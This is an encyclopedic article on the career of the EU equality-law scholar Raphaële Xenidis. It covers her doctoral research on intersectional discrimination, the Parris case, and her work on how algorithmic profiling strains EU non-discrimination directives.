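# Raphaële Xenidis: career and work in EU equality law and algorithmic discrimination

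## Who is Raphaële Xenidis, and where has she studied and worked?

Raphaële Xenidis is a French legal scholar and assistant professor of European law at Sciences Po Law School in Paris. She specialises in European equality law, which forbids employers, businesses and public bodies from treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. According to her University of Erlangen-Nuremberg (FAU) profile, *Prof. Dr. Raphaële Xenidis*, she currently studies how that law is changing as society leaves more decisions to algorithms.

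### Studies in France, Germany and Florence

Xenidis came to law from the social sciences. The fullest account of her education is University of Michigan Law School's *Raphaële Xenidis*, an undated profile from her years as a doctoral researcher. She holds a binational master's degree in political science from Sciences Po Lille and the University of Münster in Germany, and a master's in international relations from the School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS) at Johns Hopkins University. (Sciences Po Lille is a different institution from Sciences Po in Paris, where she now works.) She also has an LL.M., a master's degree in law, in comparative, European and international law from the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate university founded by European governments.

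She stayed at the EUI for her doctorate and wrote her thesis on how courts reason about discrimination. Claire Kilpatrick supervised it in Florence, and Sophie Robin-Olivier co-supervised it at the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales, a French graduate school for the social sciences. Xenidis's earlier training led her to choose a "Law and Society" approach, which looks at the effects of legal rules as well as their wording. She also helped run the EUI's Fundamental Rights Working Group, which organised lectures and conferences on human rights.

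In the same period she was a managing editor of the *European Journal of Legal Studies*, which the EUI's law department has housed since 2007. The dates of her editorship are unclear. The University of Edinburgh's research database entry, *European Journal of Legal Studies (Journal)*, lists her as a peer reviewer from January 2015 to 2020, and she may have been an editor for only part of that time.

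Xenidis and Linda Senden, then professor of European law at Utrecht University, wrote a chapter on EU non-discrimination law and artificial intelligence after a conference in November 2018. In the chapter, which appeared in 2019, Xenidis listed affiliations with both the EUI and Utrecht's department of international and European law. She had her doctorate by 25 March 2021, when her next employer, Edinburgh Law School, used the title "Dr" in *Dr Raphaële Xenidis co-authors report on Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (2021).

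### Edinburgh and Copenhagen at the same time

Xenidis was a lecturer in EU law at the University of Edinburgh and, at the same time, a fellow at iCourts, the research centre on international courts at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty. *Algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Gerards and Xenidis, 2020), a report she wrote for the European Commission with the Utrecht law professor Janneke Gerards, lists her under both universities on its title page. *Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination* (Xenidis, 2021) also gives both posts, with a postal address in Copenhagen and an Edinburgh email address.

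Xenidis's Copenhagen post was a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowship, an EU grant for individual researchers that funded PROFILE, her project on algorithmic profiling and equality law. It ran from 5 September 2020 to 4 September 2022, according to *Safeguarding Equality in the European Algorithmic Society*, her report on the project in CORDIS, the EU's research database. The dates of her Edinburgh lectureship are less clear. She held it by 2020 and still listed it, alongside the fellowship, in a 2022 study for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. She wrote that study, Bartoletti and Xenidis (2022), with Ivana Bartoletti, then global head of privacy at the technology company Wipro. In December 2022 Xenidis ran a research retreat at the University of Edinburgh, but this does not show that she was still on the staff.

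### Paris and Erlangen-Nuremberg

The Council of Europe study, published in August 2023, lists Xenidis as assistant professor of European law at Sciences Po Law School in Paris (Bartoletti and Xenidis, 2023). She therefore changed posts between the 2022 version and August 2023. She was still at Sciences Po in December 2025, when her report to the Council of Europe, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe*, covered the gaps in existing law (Xenidis, 2025). Earlier that year, the school was recruiting a researcher for a project that she leads with her colleague Rebecca Mignot-Mahdavi.

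She has kept a connection to iCourts in Copenhagen. An undated staff list includes her among the centre's global research fellows, most of whom work at universities elsewhere.

Xenidis's guest professorship at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) overlaps with her post in Paris. FAU describes her as an assistant professor at Sciences Po and a guest at FAU's Institute for Law and Technology. Her host there is Paulina Jo Pesch, junior professor of civil law and the law of digitalisation, data protection and artificial intelligence. The FAU profile doesn't include start or end dates for the stay. Xenidis had already lectured at FAU on technology law in 2022, during the PROFILE years, under the title "When computers say no".

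### Protected grounds and the four directives

She used that title again on 19 February 2024 for a lecture to the Academy of European Law, which trains judges and practising lawyers. The lecture is a good guide to the rules on which her research depends. In *When computers say no*, Xenidis (2024) called EU anti-discrimination law a "regulatory puzzle". The description is fair, because whether the law allows a given treatment depends on which characteristic is at issue and where the treatment happens.

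Article 19 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to act against discrimination on six grounds, which lawyers call the protected grounds: sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Income and postcode are not among them, so an employer who rejects everyone from a certain part of town breaks none of the EU's equality directives unless an applicant can connect the rejection with one of the six.

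Article 157 of the same treaty requires equality between men and women at work and in pay. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also bans discrimination, but its list of grounds is open, so a court could in principle recognise others. In her 2021 article, Xenidis considered how far this open list can make up for the treaty's closed list.

Most of the detail is in directives, EU laws that require each member state to reach a certain result through its own legislation. The four that matter here do not protect everyone equally. The table lists the fields that Xenidis gave for each one.

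| Protected ground | Employment | Goods and services | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial or ethnic origin | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 | Directive 2000/43 |
| Sex | Directive 2006/54 | Directive 2004/113 | No directive |
| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Directive 2000/78 | No directive | No directive |

If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic origin, she can rely on Directive 2000/43, and if it refuses her because she is a woman, she can rely on Directive 2004/113. If it refuses her because it thinks she is too old or objects to her religion, none of the four directives helps her, because EU protection on those grounds covers only employment. If the bank had turned her down for a job instead, all six grounds would be protected.

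The directives set only minimum requirements. A member state may go further, so the woman whom the bank thinks too old may well have a claim under national law, but her protection then depends on where she lives. In her report for CORDIS, Xenidis included "hierarchies of protection" in EU equality law among the problems that automated decisions expose. She listed credit, housing, healthcare and education among the areas where profiling systems now support decisions, and outside employment the directives do not cover four of the six grounds.

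### Direct and indirect discrimination

Once a case falls within one of the directives, the next question is what kind of discrimination it involves. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected ground. A warehouse manager who rejects a woman's application because he wants a man for the job discriminates directly, even if he doesn't dislike women. Xenidis told her audience that a court can find direct discrimination without proof of intent.

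Indirect discrimination is harder to spot. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and whoever applies it cannot justify it. For example, the warehouse might consider both men and women but hire only people who are at least 1.80 metres tall. The rule does not mention sex, but it excludes nearly all women and a much smaller share of men. Detecting this requires comparing groups, whereas in the first case it was enough to ask how the manager would have treated a man with the same application.

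The legal scholar Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who also works on algorithmic discrimination, has taught the distinction even more simply. In slides for a course at the same academy, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023) used South African apartheid as his example of direct discrimination. He described indirect discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but harms people of certain ethnic origins. This two-part test leaves out justification, the employer's chance to respond, which is where the difference between the two kinds begins to matter in practice.

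In principle, an employer cannot justify direct discrimination. The employer can only rely on an exception in the legislation, such as a "genuine and determining occupational requirement". For example, a film director may insist on a woman for a woman's part. The warehouse manager has no such exception, and it will not help him to argue that his staff would rather work with men.

The employer has much more room to defend the height rule. Justifications for indirect discrimination are open-ended, so he may put forward any legitimate aim, but he must then show that the rule is proportionate, meaning that it is suited to the aim and goes no further than the aim requires. He might argue that tall workers can reach the top shelves. A court would want to know how often anyone needs to reach them, and whether a ladder would do. The price of the ladder would not be a good enough answer, since purely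 economic justifications are excluded in principle. Still, he now has an argument to make, which gives an employer facing a claim good reason to present the case as one of indirect discrimination.

### Proof and remedies

People who suspect discrimination seldom have the employer's files, so EU law divides the burden of proof. The claimant must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none.

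Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice show how far this helps. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a firm that paid its staff individual supplements under a system "completely lacking in transparency". The women could show only a difference in average pay. The Court put the burden of proof on the employer, because otherwise the women would have had no effective way of enforcing equal pay. But in *Meister* (2012), it held that a job applicant has no right to information about the recruitment process. A rejected applicant often lacks even the averages that the *Danfoss* workers had, and the burden does not shift to the employer without some initial facts.

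A claimant who wins is entitled to an effective remedy, and Xenidis drew on two further judgments to explain what that can mean. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court listed sanctions that national courts may impose on a discriminating employer: publication of the finding of discrimination at the employer's expense, an order to stop, a fine, or damages for the body that brought the case. Such damages matter to equality bodies, the national public institutions that promote equal treatment and assist victims. Xenidis noted in 2025 that two newer EU directives are meant to strengthen these bodies.

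Under the other judgment, *Cresco* (2019), people disadvantaged by an unlawful rule must receive the same benefits as the favoured group until the rule is corrected. If a firm pays a Christmas bonus only to its male staff, for example, its female staff can claim the bonus too until the firm adopts a lawful scheme.

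## What did her doctoral research find about discrimination on several grounds at once?

EU equality law normally examines one protected ground at a time, such as sex or ethnic origin. Xenidis wrote her doctoral thesis about people whom this approach serves badly because their disadvantage comes from a combination of grounds.

### How the thesis changed

The early profile from University of Michigan Law School describes a comparison of four courts: the EU's Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights, and the supreme courts of the United States and Canada. Xenidis wanted to know what new tools of interpretation judges had developed for recognising discrimination, and whether these improved their reasoning. The final thesis left out the North American courts and covered lawyers, campaigners and lawmakers as well as judges. She defended it online on 4 September 2020, the day before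 PROFILE began.

The finished work, *Beyond the 'master's tools'* (Xenidis, 2020), is about the uses of intersectionality in EU and Council of Europe law. Intersectionality is the idea that forms of disadvantage such as racism and sexism can combine to produce a disadvantage that neither produces alone. The American legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term in 1989. One of her examples was *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, a 1970s case in which Black women challenged seniority-based layoffs. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so they were the first to lose their jobs. The court would let them sue as women or as Black people but not as Black women, and General Motors could answer a sex discrimination claim by pointing to the white women it had employed throughout.

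Her two supervisors, Claire Kilpatrick and Sophie Robin-Olivier (by then at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne), sat on the examining board with Bruno De Witte of the EUI and Emmanuelle Bribosia of the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

Many legal scholars had already argued that courts should take intersectionality seriously. Xenidis asked who in the legal system tries to use it, why, and how this affects the protection of equality. She called this a "law in action" account, meaning that she studied what people do with the law as well as what the texts provide. She looked at advocacy, lawmaking, how litigants frame their claims, and how judges reason. Her fairly hopeful conclusion was that judges' responses to intersectionality have extended the boundaries of non-discrimination rights in Europe.

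The title alludes to Audre Lorde, the Black American poet and essayist, who told a feminist conference in New York in 1979 that "the master's tools will never dismantle the master's house". Lorde was rebuking the organisers for excluding Black, poor and lesbian women almost entirely from the programme. Applied to law, her line raises doubt about whether people left out by legal categories can achieve anything by arguing within them. The subtitle, "putting intersectionality to work", suggests that Xenidis thought they could, if they brought in ideas from outside the law.

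### How multiple discrimination entered EU law

The EUI kept the full text of her thesis under embargo until September 2024, but Xenidis had published a long chapter on the same problem two years before her defence. In *Multiple Discrimination in EU Anti-Discrimination Law* (Xenidis, 2018), she used EU law's term "multiple discrimination" for any discrimination on more than one ground.

Some discrimination on several grounds gives courts no special trouble. If a firm harasses an older worker because of his ethnic origin and later refuses him a promotion because of his age, he can bring two separate claims. Intersectional discrimination is harder for courts. An employer's ban on religious dress, for example, may not affect a Muslim man or a Christian woman, but Muslim women who wear a headscarf have to choose between it and the job. A court that compares all women with all men, or all Muslims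 with everyone else, may miss much of the harm.

In a 2015 EU survey that Xenidis cited, about a quarter of reported discrimination involved more than one ground. In a 2008 survey of ethnic minorities and immigrants by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, the share was about 38%.

Multiple discrimination reached the EU's agenda mainly through women's organisations. EU law had long prohibited discrimination only on grounds of nationality and sex, so these organisations were well established in Brussels when the Treaty of Amsterdam (1997) opened the way to other grounds. In 1995 the European Parliament had already published a report, commissioned by the European Women's Lobby, on the discrimination that Black and migrant women faced at work and in immigration procedures. In Xenidis's account, the Lobby took up the subject because it feared that sex equality would lose money and attention to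 the new grounds, and because it wanted allies among the groups that campaigned on them. The idea of multiple discrimination helped with both, since if women suffered discrimination on every ground, every new law had to take them into account. Some other organisations objected to the ranking this implied, with sex first and the other grounds added on.

The campaign influenced Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78, whose preambles both state that women are "often the victims of multiple discrimination". But a preamble only guides interpretation, and neither directive defines the term. The directives on sex equality do not mention it.

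EU law now prohibited discrimination on many grounds, under separate directives with different scopes and exceptions. Because some people suffered discrimination on several grounds, the EU institutions had a good reason to treat all this as one policy. The Commission argued along these lines in 2004, and most member states came to have a single equality body for all grounds. Xenidis was sceptical, and thought that talk of multiple discrimination had made a fragmented body of law look unified without doing much about the problem itself. In 2008 the Commission proposed a directive to prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation outside employment. The Parliament wanted it to define and ban multiple discrimination, but the Council, where every government has to agree, had still not adopted it when she wrote.

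### What the Court of Justice offered

Without a binding rule on discrimination on several grounds, victims depended on the judges. Xenidis found ten cases up to March 2017 in which someone had brought a claim on several grounds to the Court of Justice. The Court disposed of three without ruling on discrimination, and used a single-ground analysis in five of the other seven. The law itself may be part of the reason there were so few cases, because a lawyer who has to prove each ground separately will usually do better to argue only the strongest.

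In *Z.* (2014), a woman born without a uterus had a child through a surrogate mother, and her employer refused her maternity leave. The Court compared her with fathers who have children through surrogacy and found no sex discrimination. It also rejected her disability claim, reasoning that her condition did not impair her ability to work. Xenidis objected that the Court had missed how sex and disability together had kept the woman from legally counting as a mother.

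But she also found judgments that later claimants could build on. Johann Odar's employer reduced his severance pay because, as a severely disabled man, he could retire early. In *Odar* (2012) the Court found discrimination on the ground of disability alone, but its reasoning took age into account, since severely disabled people have more trouble finding work as they approach retirement. In *Meister*, the applicant who had no right to see the employer's files had alleged discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin together. When a case involves several grounds, it is often unclear with whom a court should compare the claimant. The Advocate General in *Meister* recommended looking at the wider factual context where no comparator is available, and Xenidis thought that this could help in other cases too.

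### Parris v Trinity College Dublin

David Parris's case was the first in which the Court was asked directly about a combination of grounds. Parris lectured in French at Trinity College Dublin from 1972 to 2010 and had lived with his partner for over 30 years. The college's pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a member's spouse and, from 2011, to a civil partner, but only if the couple had married or registered their partnership before the member turned 60 (*ECJ 24 November 2016, case C-443/15 (Parris), Sex discrimination*, *European Employment Law Cases*, 2017).

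Parris, born in 1946, registered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, at 63, but Irish law did not recognise such partnerships until 1 January 2011, the day after he retired. (The 2018 chapter misdates this change to 2015, when Ireland opened marriage to same-sex couples.) The college refused his request for his partner to receive the pension.

A straight colleague of the same age could have married in time, and a gay colleague born ten years later could have registered a partnership in time. Only gay members born before 1951 could not have done either in time. The Irish Labour Court therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the rule discriminated on the ground of sexual orientation; if not, on the ground of age; and if not, on the two grounds combined.

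Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court before it ruled, found for Parris on each ground alone, but preferred to base the case on both grounds together. She wrote that the judgment "will reflect real life only if it duly analyses the combination". She added that when two grounds combine, the employee's interests may weigh more heavily in the proportionality test.

The judges rejected all of Parris's claims. They agreed with Kokott that there was no direct discrimination on the ground of sexual orientation, since the rule did not refer to it, but unlike her they found no indirect discrimination either. Parris's difficulty came from Irish law as it stood when he turned 60, and EU law did not require Ireland to introduce civil partnership earlier, to backdate it, or to make transitional arrangements for older couples.

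On age, the Court accepted that the rule treated people who married after 60 worse than those who married before. But it applied the exception in Article 6(2) of Directive 2000/78, which lets occupational pension schemes fix ages for entitlement to certain benefits.

The Court also found no discrimination on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation. It held that discrimination may rest on several grounds, but that there is "no new category of discrimination resulting from the combination" where the claimant has not established discrimination on any of the grounds in isolation. Parris had not established discrimination on either ground.

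### Was the Court right to be cautious?

Respectable arguments support the judgment. The preamble to Directive 2000/78 leaves marital status, and the benefits that depend on it, to national law, and member states disagreed deeply about same-sex couples. According to Wintemute's *Same-sex survivor pensions in the CJEU (Parris) and the UKSC (Walker)* (2017), the European Commission supported the pension scheme and argued that a ruling for Parris would force Ireland to recognise his partnership retrospectively.

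The legislation gave the judges little basis for recognising a combined claim. Its preamble mentioned multiple discrimination only in connection with women, and governments had been arguing since 2008 about whether to ban it. If the Court had created the category itself, it would also have had to decide how the exceptions applied, such as whether a claimant could get round a pension scheme's lawful age limit by adding a second ground. Tryfonidou (2016), a critic of the judgment, conceded that combined claims are difficult, partly because EU law protects some grounds more strongly than others. That difficulty was smaller in this case because age and sexual orientation fall under the same directive.

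The argument about retrospective recognition is the weakest part of the defence. Parris wanted a pension for his partner after his own future death, and by 2011 Irish law recognised the couple. Wintemute complained that the Court had treated turning 60 as if it were dying. Tryfonidou thought an exception for people who had been legally unable to comply would have been enough, and Ireland could have kept its own date for civil partnership. Such an exception would hardly have defeated the rule's purpose, since the rule was aimed, in Wintemute's account, at people who marry an ailing pensioner for the money.

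But Wintemute thought the Court should have found direct discrimination on the ground of sexual orientation alone, as it had in *Hay* (2013), where a French employer reserved benefits for staff who married at a time when gay couples could not marry. That solution needs no new category, so one can think Parris should have won and still doubt that his case proves the need for intersectional analysis.

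Xenidis thought the Court should have started with the combination of grounds. Requiring separate proof for each ground makes discrimination harder to prove in exactly those cases where the harm shows only when the grounds are examined together. She compared the result to *DeGraffenreid*, where the American judges had refused to create a "super remedy" for Black women. She also criticised the Irish court for raising the combination only in case the other two claims failed, which made it easier for the Court of Justice to avoid the issue, and Kokott for not explaining how a combined test would work in practice. In *Multiple Discrimination in EU Law* (Xenidis, 2018), a training session for practitioners, she called the judgment "a missed opportunity".

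*Parris* also fits badly with the thesis's finding that judges have extended non-discrimination rights, which the Strasbourg case law supports better. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination "on any ground such as" those it lists, so a judge there does not have to fit a claimant into a closed set of categories. *Multiple and intersectional discrimination in the case law of the European Courts* (Xenidis, 2019) compares *Parris* with *B.S. v Spain* (2012), a police violence case in which the Strasbourg court found discrimination and referred to the applicant's "particular vulnerability" as an African woman working as a prostitute. The Council of Europe's *Preventing and Combating Intersectional Discrimination in Europe* reports that the court went further in *F.M. v Russia* (2024) and recognised intersectional discrimination.

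In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice decided two headscarf cases, *Achbita* and *Bougnaoui*, which Xenidis counted as failures to recognise intersectional discrimination. She later proposed a test for dress codes like those in the two cases, in the *European equality law review* (2023) of the European network of legal experts in gender equality and non-discrimination.

### The Pay Transparency Directive

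The EU finally defined intersectional discrimination in 2023, in Article 3 of a directive on equal pay, the Pay Transparency Directive (2023/970). The definition covers discrimination based on sex together with one or more of the grounds in Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78. The preamble, which Dillmann and Müller quote in *A Short Note on Intersectionality and EU Law*, gives Roma women, women with disabilities and young or elderly women as examples. Sex must always be one of the grounds, which reflects the lasting influence of the women's organisations of the 1990s. A claim like Parris's, on age and sexual orientation, would therefore still fall outside the definition.

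On 8 December 2025, Xenidis trained legal practitioners in how to use the European pay transparency directive, six months before the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Her slides, *Discrimination intersectionnelle et directive européenne sur la transparence salariale* (Xenidis, 2025), list 30 European countries, of which only Austria, Belgium, Germany, Norway and Spain explicitly banned intersectional discrimination in their equality legislation.

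The directive should make some cases easier to bring. Its preamble invites courts to consider the combination of grounds when they choose a comparator or assess proportionality, roughly as Kokott had wanted in *Parris*. A claimant who has no real person to compare herself with may use statistics or show how the employer would have treated someone else in a comparable situation. An employer who breaks the transparency rules must prove there was no pay discrimination.

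Discrimination on several grounds remains hard to prove. A Roma woman who suspects that her firm underpays her can ask for the average pay of men and of women doing the same work, but the directive does not entitle her to averages by ethnic origin, and employers have no new duty to collect them. Xenidis suggested that practitioners use national statistics and investigations by equality bodies instead.

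Courts may also take intersectional discrimination into account when they set compensation and penalties. Xenidis told the practitioners that victims do not automatically receive a higher sum, but she gave two reasons to award one. A higher sum might encourage victims to report discrimination and take it to court. Employers also have a duty towards workers who are especially vulnerable because of a combination of disadvantages, so failing to protect them may justify greater liability than usual.

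## How did she come to study discrimination by algorithms?

Xenidis began writing about algorithms while she was still working on her thesis. After the conference in November 2018, she and Linda Senden examined how EU equality law would cope with computer systems that score, sort or select people. Xenidis and Senden (2020), in *EU non-discrimination law in the era of artificial intelligence*, mapped the problems and left most of the solutions to later research. (Xenidis has also dated the chapter 2019.)

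### How a system learns to discriminate

The chapter is mainly about machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a firm automates promotions by training a system on the records of people it promoted before, with every mention of sex deleted. The system may still link promotion to long working hours. Women, who do more of the caring at home, will then score lower, even though nobody intended this.

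Working hours serve here as a proxy for sex. Lawyers call it proxy discrimination when a protected group is disadvantaged through data that correlate with the protected ground. In another of the chapter's examples, a system used the distance between home and workplace to predict how long employees would stay in a job. It gave low scores to the residents of a poor area. Ethnic groups often live in different districts, and most of these residents belonged to a minority. Hiding the protected ground from the system does not prevent this. Xenidis later pointed out that it also makes the bias harder to detect, since nobody can compare men's and women's scores without knowing each person's sex.

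### Where the directives come under strain

Xenidis and Senden found that EU law covers employment fairly well. They cited an experiment in which Muhammad Ali and colleagues placed job advertisements on Facebook and chose the same audience for each. In extreme cases, Facebook's delivery system showed supermarket cashier jobs to an audience that was 85% female, and lumberjack jobs to one that was 90% male. Advertising a job is part of recruitment, so the employment directives apply. But if the same system shows a loan advertisement mostly to men, Directive 2004/113 does not protect women, because it excludes the content of advertising.

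Most cases of algorithmic discrimination will probably count as indirect discrimination, since few developers would openly program a system to mark people down for their sex or ethnic origin. A claimant can then rely on the system's results without knowing how it works. But the employer may try to justify those results, and accurate prediction is an obvious aim to cite. Xenidis and Senden expected the Court of Justice to be stricter than some other scholars did, and to ask whether a less harmful method would have achieved the same aim. Their main support was *Achbita*, where the Court would accept a ban on religious dress only for staff who dealt with customers. *Achbita* is rather thin support, since the Court was willing to accept the ban for those staff.

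Xenidis and Senden worried more about enforcement. Gabrielle Defrenne, a Belgian air hostess, needed over a decade and three references to the Court of Justice to establish her rights to equal treatment, but she at least knew that her employer was responsible. Someone rejected by an algorithm may not know that it treated others better, or whether to sue the firm that built it or the firm that used it. They therefore wanted public bodies to do more, and suggested that independent firms test and certify systems. They also thought algorithms had an advantage over human decision-makers, because an investigator can rerun a program with one detail of an application changed but can't do the same with a manager's judgement.

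### PROFILE's three questions

Xenidis took up these problems in PROFILE, a project for which she won funding under a 2019 call. According to CORDIS's *Researching the impact of AI on human rights and equality*, she asked how algorithmic discrimination differs from human discrimination, how it disrupts EU equality law, and what solutions lawmakers and courts could find inside or outside that law.

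In her final report in CORDIS, she answers the first question by classifying the harms that algorithms cause, and concludes that algorithms both create and amplify complex forms of inequality. On the second question, she found that EU law offers no easy redress for discrimination based on a combination of grounds, on proxies or on people's behaviour. These correspond to the three incompatibilities in her article "Tuning EU equality law to algorithmic discrimination". She had presented an early version of the article in October 2019, before the fellowship began. For each of the three, she looked for a remedy in parts of EU law that courts seldom use.

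### Combinations of grounds

The first incompatibility comes from the single-ground approach she had studied in her doctorate. A profiling system can combine many details about the same person.

An invented example shows what a court can miss. An employer's model assesses 400 applicants, 100 from each of four groups, and selects the following numbers:

| Invented example | Men | Women | Selected in each racial group |
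|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Black applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Selected of each sex | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The model selects Black women at two-thirds of the rate for white women or Black men, even though its overall selection rates are the same for women and men, and for Black and white applicants. Under *Parris*, a Black woman it rejected would first have to establish discrimination on one ground alone, and the overall rates would not help her do so. She could ask the court to compare her only with Black men, to isolate sex, or only with white women, to isolate race, but a court that agreed would already be considering the two grounds in combination.

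White men have the same low rate in this example, and they could complain too, since EU law protects both sexes and every ethnic origin. A court could not distinguish the two groups by their percentages. Xenidis wants courts to take a "substantive" approach to equality, which considers the disadvantages a group already suffers. Under that approach, the Black women would have the stronger case.

Gaps in real systems rarely cancel out so neatly. Xenidis cited a test of commercial face recognition software by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, in which the programs got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong in 20.8% to 34.7% of cases. The programs also did worse on women than on men and on darker-skinned people than on lighter-skinned people, so a test for gender or skin colour alone would have revealed a problem but understated it for darker-skinned women.

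She proposed building on the words "multiple discrimination" in the preambles of the two 2000 directives and extending them beyond women, although both preambles were already in force when the Court rejected a combined claim in *Parris*. She found some support in a 2017 draft of the still unadopted directive on goods and services, which prohibited discrimination on "one or more" grounds. An Advocate General had also described a permanent ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men as a combination of sex and sexual orientation discrimination. If courts recognised combined claims, Black women in the example could use their own selection rate as initial evidence.

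### Proxies

The second incompatibility concerns cause and correlation. In direct discrimination, the protected ground has to be the reason for the treatment, but a machine learning system finds only that certain data tend to occur together. The Court of Justice has not been consistent about how closely a proxy must match a protected ground before the two are treated as the same. It treats discrimination because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, but in *Jyske Finans* (2017) it held that a person's country of birth was not enough in itself to show ethnic origin. A claimant who relies on a weaker proxy, such as a postcode or shopping history, will therefore struggle.

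Xenidis offered two ways round this. The first begins with judgments that protect people who do not belong to the group in question. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters out of reach in a mostly Roma district, and a woman there who was not Roma could still rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court protected a mother whose employer had treated her badly because of her child's disability. By the same reasoning, if a system lowers a jobseeker's score because it classifies her as disabled, she suffers direct discrimination even if the classification is wrong, and regardless of which data led to it.

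This works well where the system makes such a classification, but many systems never do. The one that measured the distance to work used only a number of kilometres and needed no category for ethnic origin.

Her second route relies on *Feryn*, in which a company director had said publicly that he would not employ immigrants. The Court found direct discrimination although no rejected applicant had come forward, because the statement was likely to deter people from applying. Xenidis thought courts could treat skewed job advertising in the same way, as a harm to the whole group. But the director's statement was public, and people who never see an advertisement have no reason to suspect discrimination. In her 2024 lecture, Xenidis described internet users as "trapped" inside their own reality.

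She accepted that neither route settles how closely a proxy must be linked to a protected ground, and asked judges to interpret the grounds broadly. She drew on the legal scholar Dagmar Schiek's proposal to organise equality law around race, gender and disability, with related characteristics in "orbit" around them. A postcode could then count as part of race where the two are closely connected, although judges would still have to decide how close the connection must be.

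### Groups that the law does not recognise

The third incompatibility is that the directives protect a closed list of grounds, while algorithms can sort people in ways that match none of them. An insurer might use data on sleep, diet and exercise to raise the premiums of people it considers risky. If many companies did the same, those people could become poorer, and their poverty could lower their scores in the next round. Some of the groups an algorithm creates might mean nothing to people, so their members would not know they had anything in common.

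Here Xenidis turned to Article 21 of the Charter, whose list of protected grounds is open. The European Court of Human Rights has used the similar list in the European Convention to protect prisoners, asylum seekers and people with HIV, and the Court of Justice could follow its example. She acknowledged two obstacles. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and in *Kaltoft* (2014) the Court of Justice refused to add obesity to the protected grounds, although it accepted that obesity can count as a disability if it hinders a person's working life.

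A harder problem is that every scoring system disadvantages somebody, so a court that added protected grounds would need a reason to protect people who sleep badly but not, for example, people who drive badly. Xenidis wrote that the law alone cannot provide a standard for choosing, and that the moral purpose of EU equality law has never been made clear. This is the most ambitious of her three remedies and gives judges the least guidance.

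### Who gives the instruction?

To answer PROFILE's third question, on solutions, she turned to another rule that courts seldom use. Under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78, an instruction to discriminate is itself discrimination. If a landlord tells an estate agent to turn away Roma tenants, he breaks the law even if no Roma family ever applies. In her final report, Xenidis proposed that lawyers develop this rule into a duty to take reasonable steps to stop algorithmic bias from leading to discrimination. She thought it could also clarify who is liable.

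An instruction to discriminate seems to need someone to give it, which makes the concept hard to apply to algorithms. For example, a firm's recruitment system might learn to mark down applicants from a mostly minority district, although the programmers never told it to and the manager's only instruction to the recruiters was to interview the applicants with the highest scores. The system cannot be a defendant. Xenidis and Senden had already observed that machine learning can discriminate "even when not instructed to".

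In *Algorithmic governance in Europe*, a later set of training slides, Xenidis treated the automated system itself as the instruction, and failure to prevent bias as negligence. On this view, the recruiters act on a score much as they would on an order. Responsibility would then most naturally fall on whoever put the system in place without checking it, though she does not spell this out in the slides. In her 2024 lecture, she had also mentioned vicarious liability, which makes employers answer for wrongs their staff commit at work, as a possible model.

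Dewhurst and Buendia's survey of national laws, *Instructions to discriminate under EU and National Law* (2025), gives the idea some support. It found that 11 member states also cover less explicit forms of instruction, such as pressure or encouragement. In *Bączkowski v Poland* (2007), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that an official's stated opinion may be enough. A score that staff usually follow has a similar effect. But the Court of Justice has never ruled on what "instruction to discriminate" means, and member states are almost evenly divided on whether the person giving the instruction must have authority over the person receiving it.

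Even the broad national definitions assume that somebody has expressed a wish to treat a group worse, which a firm that failed to test its software has not done. Dewhurst and Buendia do recommend using the ban against discriminatory AI, but they had mainly deliberate discrimination in mind. Their example is an Irish insurer whose online system refused travel insurance quotations to people over 65. The age limit itself was the instruction, and the Irish tribunal could find direct discrimination without the concept of an instruction. (Xenidis is the senior expert on AI in the network that published their report.) Applied to a rule that the system has learned by itself, her proposal stretches the word "instruction" so far that new legislation would be a safer basis than a court's interpretation.

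The word "reasonable" also needs care, because an employer can already be liable for discrimination without being at fault. If reasonable precautions became a defence, victims would be worse off than they are now. Xenidis raised the same problem when she asked how the fault rules in the Commission's proposed AI liability directive would fit with a no-fault system. The duty she proposes would therefore work best as an addition to existing claims. It could apply before anyone had suffered harm, which is also the main attraction of the rule on instructions.

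### Two studies for European institutions

Xenidis also wrote for policymakers in these years. The European Commission published her study with Janneke Gerards on 10 March 2021, according to Edinburgh Law School. They prepared it within the European network of legal experts in gender equality and non-discrimination, which has experts on the law of individual countries. The study covers EU and national law and includes examples of good practice.

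Gerards and Xenidis found that trade secrets make discrimination harder to prove, and that responsibility is difficult to assign when several firms have contributed to a system. But they thought AI could also help, for example by searching large numbers of job advertisements for discriminatory wording. They recommended a mix of legal, educational and technical measures under the name PROTECT. *Algorithmic Discrimination*, Leading with AI's account of a talk by Xenidis, expands this as "Prevent, Redress, Open, Train, Explain, Control, Test". Developers and authorities can take most of these steps before a case reaches court, which fits the doubts about individual lawsuits in Xenidis's chapter with Senden.

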